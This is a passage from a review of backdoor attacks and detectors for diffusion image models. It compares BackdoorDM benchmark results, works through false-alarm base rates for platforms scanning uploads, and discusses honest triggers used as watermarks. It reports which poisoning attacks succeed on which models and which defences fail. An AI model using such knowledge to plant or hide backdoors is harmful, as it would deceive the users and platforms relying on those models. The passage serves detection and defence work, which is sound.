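Their evidence comes from MasqLoRA on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates. It is also unclear how far a benign adapter can separate two phrases. An adapter trained to link "sks dog" to a particular dog might also move that phrase away from "dog", so a platform would first need measurements from many personalised adapters.

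### Attacks and defences in one benchmark

Most of the detectors have been compared only in papers that introduced a competing detector. BackdoorDM, the 2025 benchmark by Lin and colleagues, ran nine existing attacks and four existing defences in one set of experiments. It used CIFAR-10 for triggers in the noise and mainly Stable Diffusion v1.5 for triggers in the prompt. The conditions were similar but not identical, since TrojDiff, for example, had a different trigger from BadDiffusion and was trained for 500 epochs instead of 50.

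Some attacks were less effective than in the original papers. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack that turns faces into a cat when eyeglasses appear in the noise. With half the data poisoned and 50 epochs of training, the MSE was 0.26 and the FID was 57.4. Chou and colleagues had reported an MSE of 0.003 and an FID of 7.4 with less poisoning but 100 epochs. Lin and colleagues suggest that the attack needs longer training on large images.

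Success also depended heavily on the type of target. BadT2I added a patch in 99.6 per cent of attempts and a black-and-white style in 91.3 per cent, but turned dogs into cats in only 40.3 per cent. The first two targets don't contradict the prompt, which may make them easier to learn. BiBadDiff, an attack that changes only the training data, succeeded 34.1 per cent of the time and badly degraded ordinary images, with an FID of 105. In these tests, attackers who controlled the training did much better than one who could only add bad examples to the dataset.

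An attack's success rate on one version of a model does not reliably predict the risk on another. Stable Diffusion v2.0 was harder to attack, though Rickrolling the Artist still succeeded 83.7 per cent of the time. BadT2I's success rate for turning dogs into cats fell to 8.3 per cent, and that of the personalisation attack with DreamBooth fell from 51.3 to 4.4 per cent.

Defences had mixed results. TERD, which reconstructs the trigger, correctly classified all noise inputs, clean and triggered, for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. These tests used the grey box and Hello Kitty triggers, and the published results do not include TERD's performance on the benchmark's invisible trigger.

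Elijah was also tested as a way to remove backdoors. It disabled the BadDiffusion backdoor, raising the MSE to the target from 0.02 to 0.36, but did not change the MSE for the invisible trigger. With the invisible trigger, the FID of ordinary images improved from about 58 to 19 even though the backdoor remained, so image quality alone can't show whether a repair worked.

For triggers in the prompt, Lin and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms before generating an image. Adding their reported changes to the original success rates for turning dogs into cats gives these results:

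| Attack | Success before | Success with synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 96.8% | 100% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% |
| Personalisation (Textual Inversion) | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |

Replacing words with synonyms can break a trigger made of words, but it may leave BadT2I's trigger in place because that trigger is an invisible character. This doesn't explain why BadT2I's success rate doubled. The new rates are round numbers, so they may come from a small number of images.

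The benchmark's figures for T2IShield are harder to use. They show attack success falling to zero for every attack that replaces an object, but accuracy on ordinary prompts also falls to zero, from 83.4 per cent for the Rickrolling the Artist attack. Either the defence made the models useless or the table contains an error, so these results are no reason to choose T2IShield.

### How many alarms are right

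The rarity of backdoors matters most to a platform that scans every upload. Suppose that 0.2 per cent of 100,000 models have a backdoor (nobody knows the real figure), and that a detector catches 97 per cent of those and wrongly flags 3 per cent of clean models.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 200 | 99,800 |
| Flagged | 194 | 2,994 |
| Passed | 6 | 96,806 |

Only 194 of the 3,188 alarms, about 6 per cent, are correct. A platform that deleted every flagged model would remove about 15 harmless models for each backdoored one.

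The scan is still useful for deciding what to examine next. A flagged model is about 30 times as likely to have a backdoor as one picked at random. About one in 16,000 of the models that pass has a backdoor, compared with one in 500 of all the models scanned.

A second test on the flagged models would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. With the same error rates, it would keep 188 of the true alarms and about 90 of the false ones, so roughly two thirds of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two detectors that use the same feature of the weights would probably make many of the same mistakes. A better second test might generate images or compare related phrases.

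Asking a narrower question can also reduce false alarms. The age classifier in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* made no confident age predictions for 657 adapters on other subjects or 100 adapters of people without an age label. But zero errors among 757 adapters is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, or 400 false alarms in 100,000 uploads.

When someone checks a single downloaded model, the probability of a backdoor after an alarm depends on what else they know about the model. If they had already put the probability at 10 per cent because the model came from an unknown account and had no training record, an alarm from the same detector would raise it to 78 per cent.

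### Triggers with an honest purpose

A detector's alarm does not prove malice, even when the model does contain a trigger. Some publishers of personalised adapters list their trigger words openly, and Yuan and colleagues found "sks" and "ohwx" among those on Civitai. A detector may respond to an openly listed word as it would to a backdoor.

Owners may also plant triggers as watermarks, to prove that a copied model is theirs. They have a reason to keep the trigger secret, since a thief who knew the trigger could try to remove it.

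*GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual backdoor to control who can use a model. Its models repair or sharpen pictures, but work properly only when the input contains a valid signature, a faint pattern supplied by the owner. Without the signature, the model produces a warning image. The method controls access rather than proving ownership, but it relies on the same kind of conditional training as a backdoor.

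Qin and colleagues' first version used one fixed signature for every picture. They showed that a thief with the weights could recover a working substitute for this signature by optimisation, much as a defender reconstructs an attacker's trigger. They therefore trained a separate network, which the owner keeps private, to give each picture its own signature. A thief or inspector searching for one fixed pattern would expose the first version but should fail on the second.

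An inspector who finds a trigger has to compare what it produces with what the publisher disclosed. An undisclosed logo may be a watermark, but violent images in response to "high-quality" would be hard to explain innocently. The inspector can also ask the publisher to name the trigger and describe the output it is meant to produce. A correct answer is evidence that the publisher knew about the trigger, but an attacker who planted it could also answer correctly, so the decision to use the model should depend on what the trigger does.
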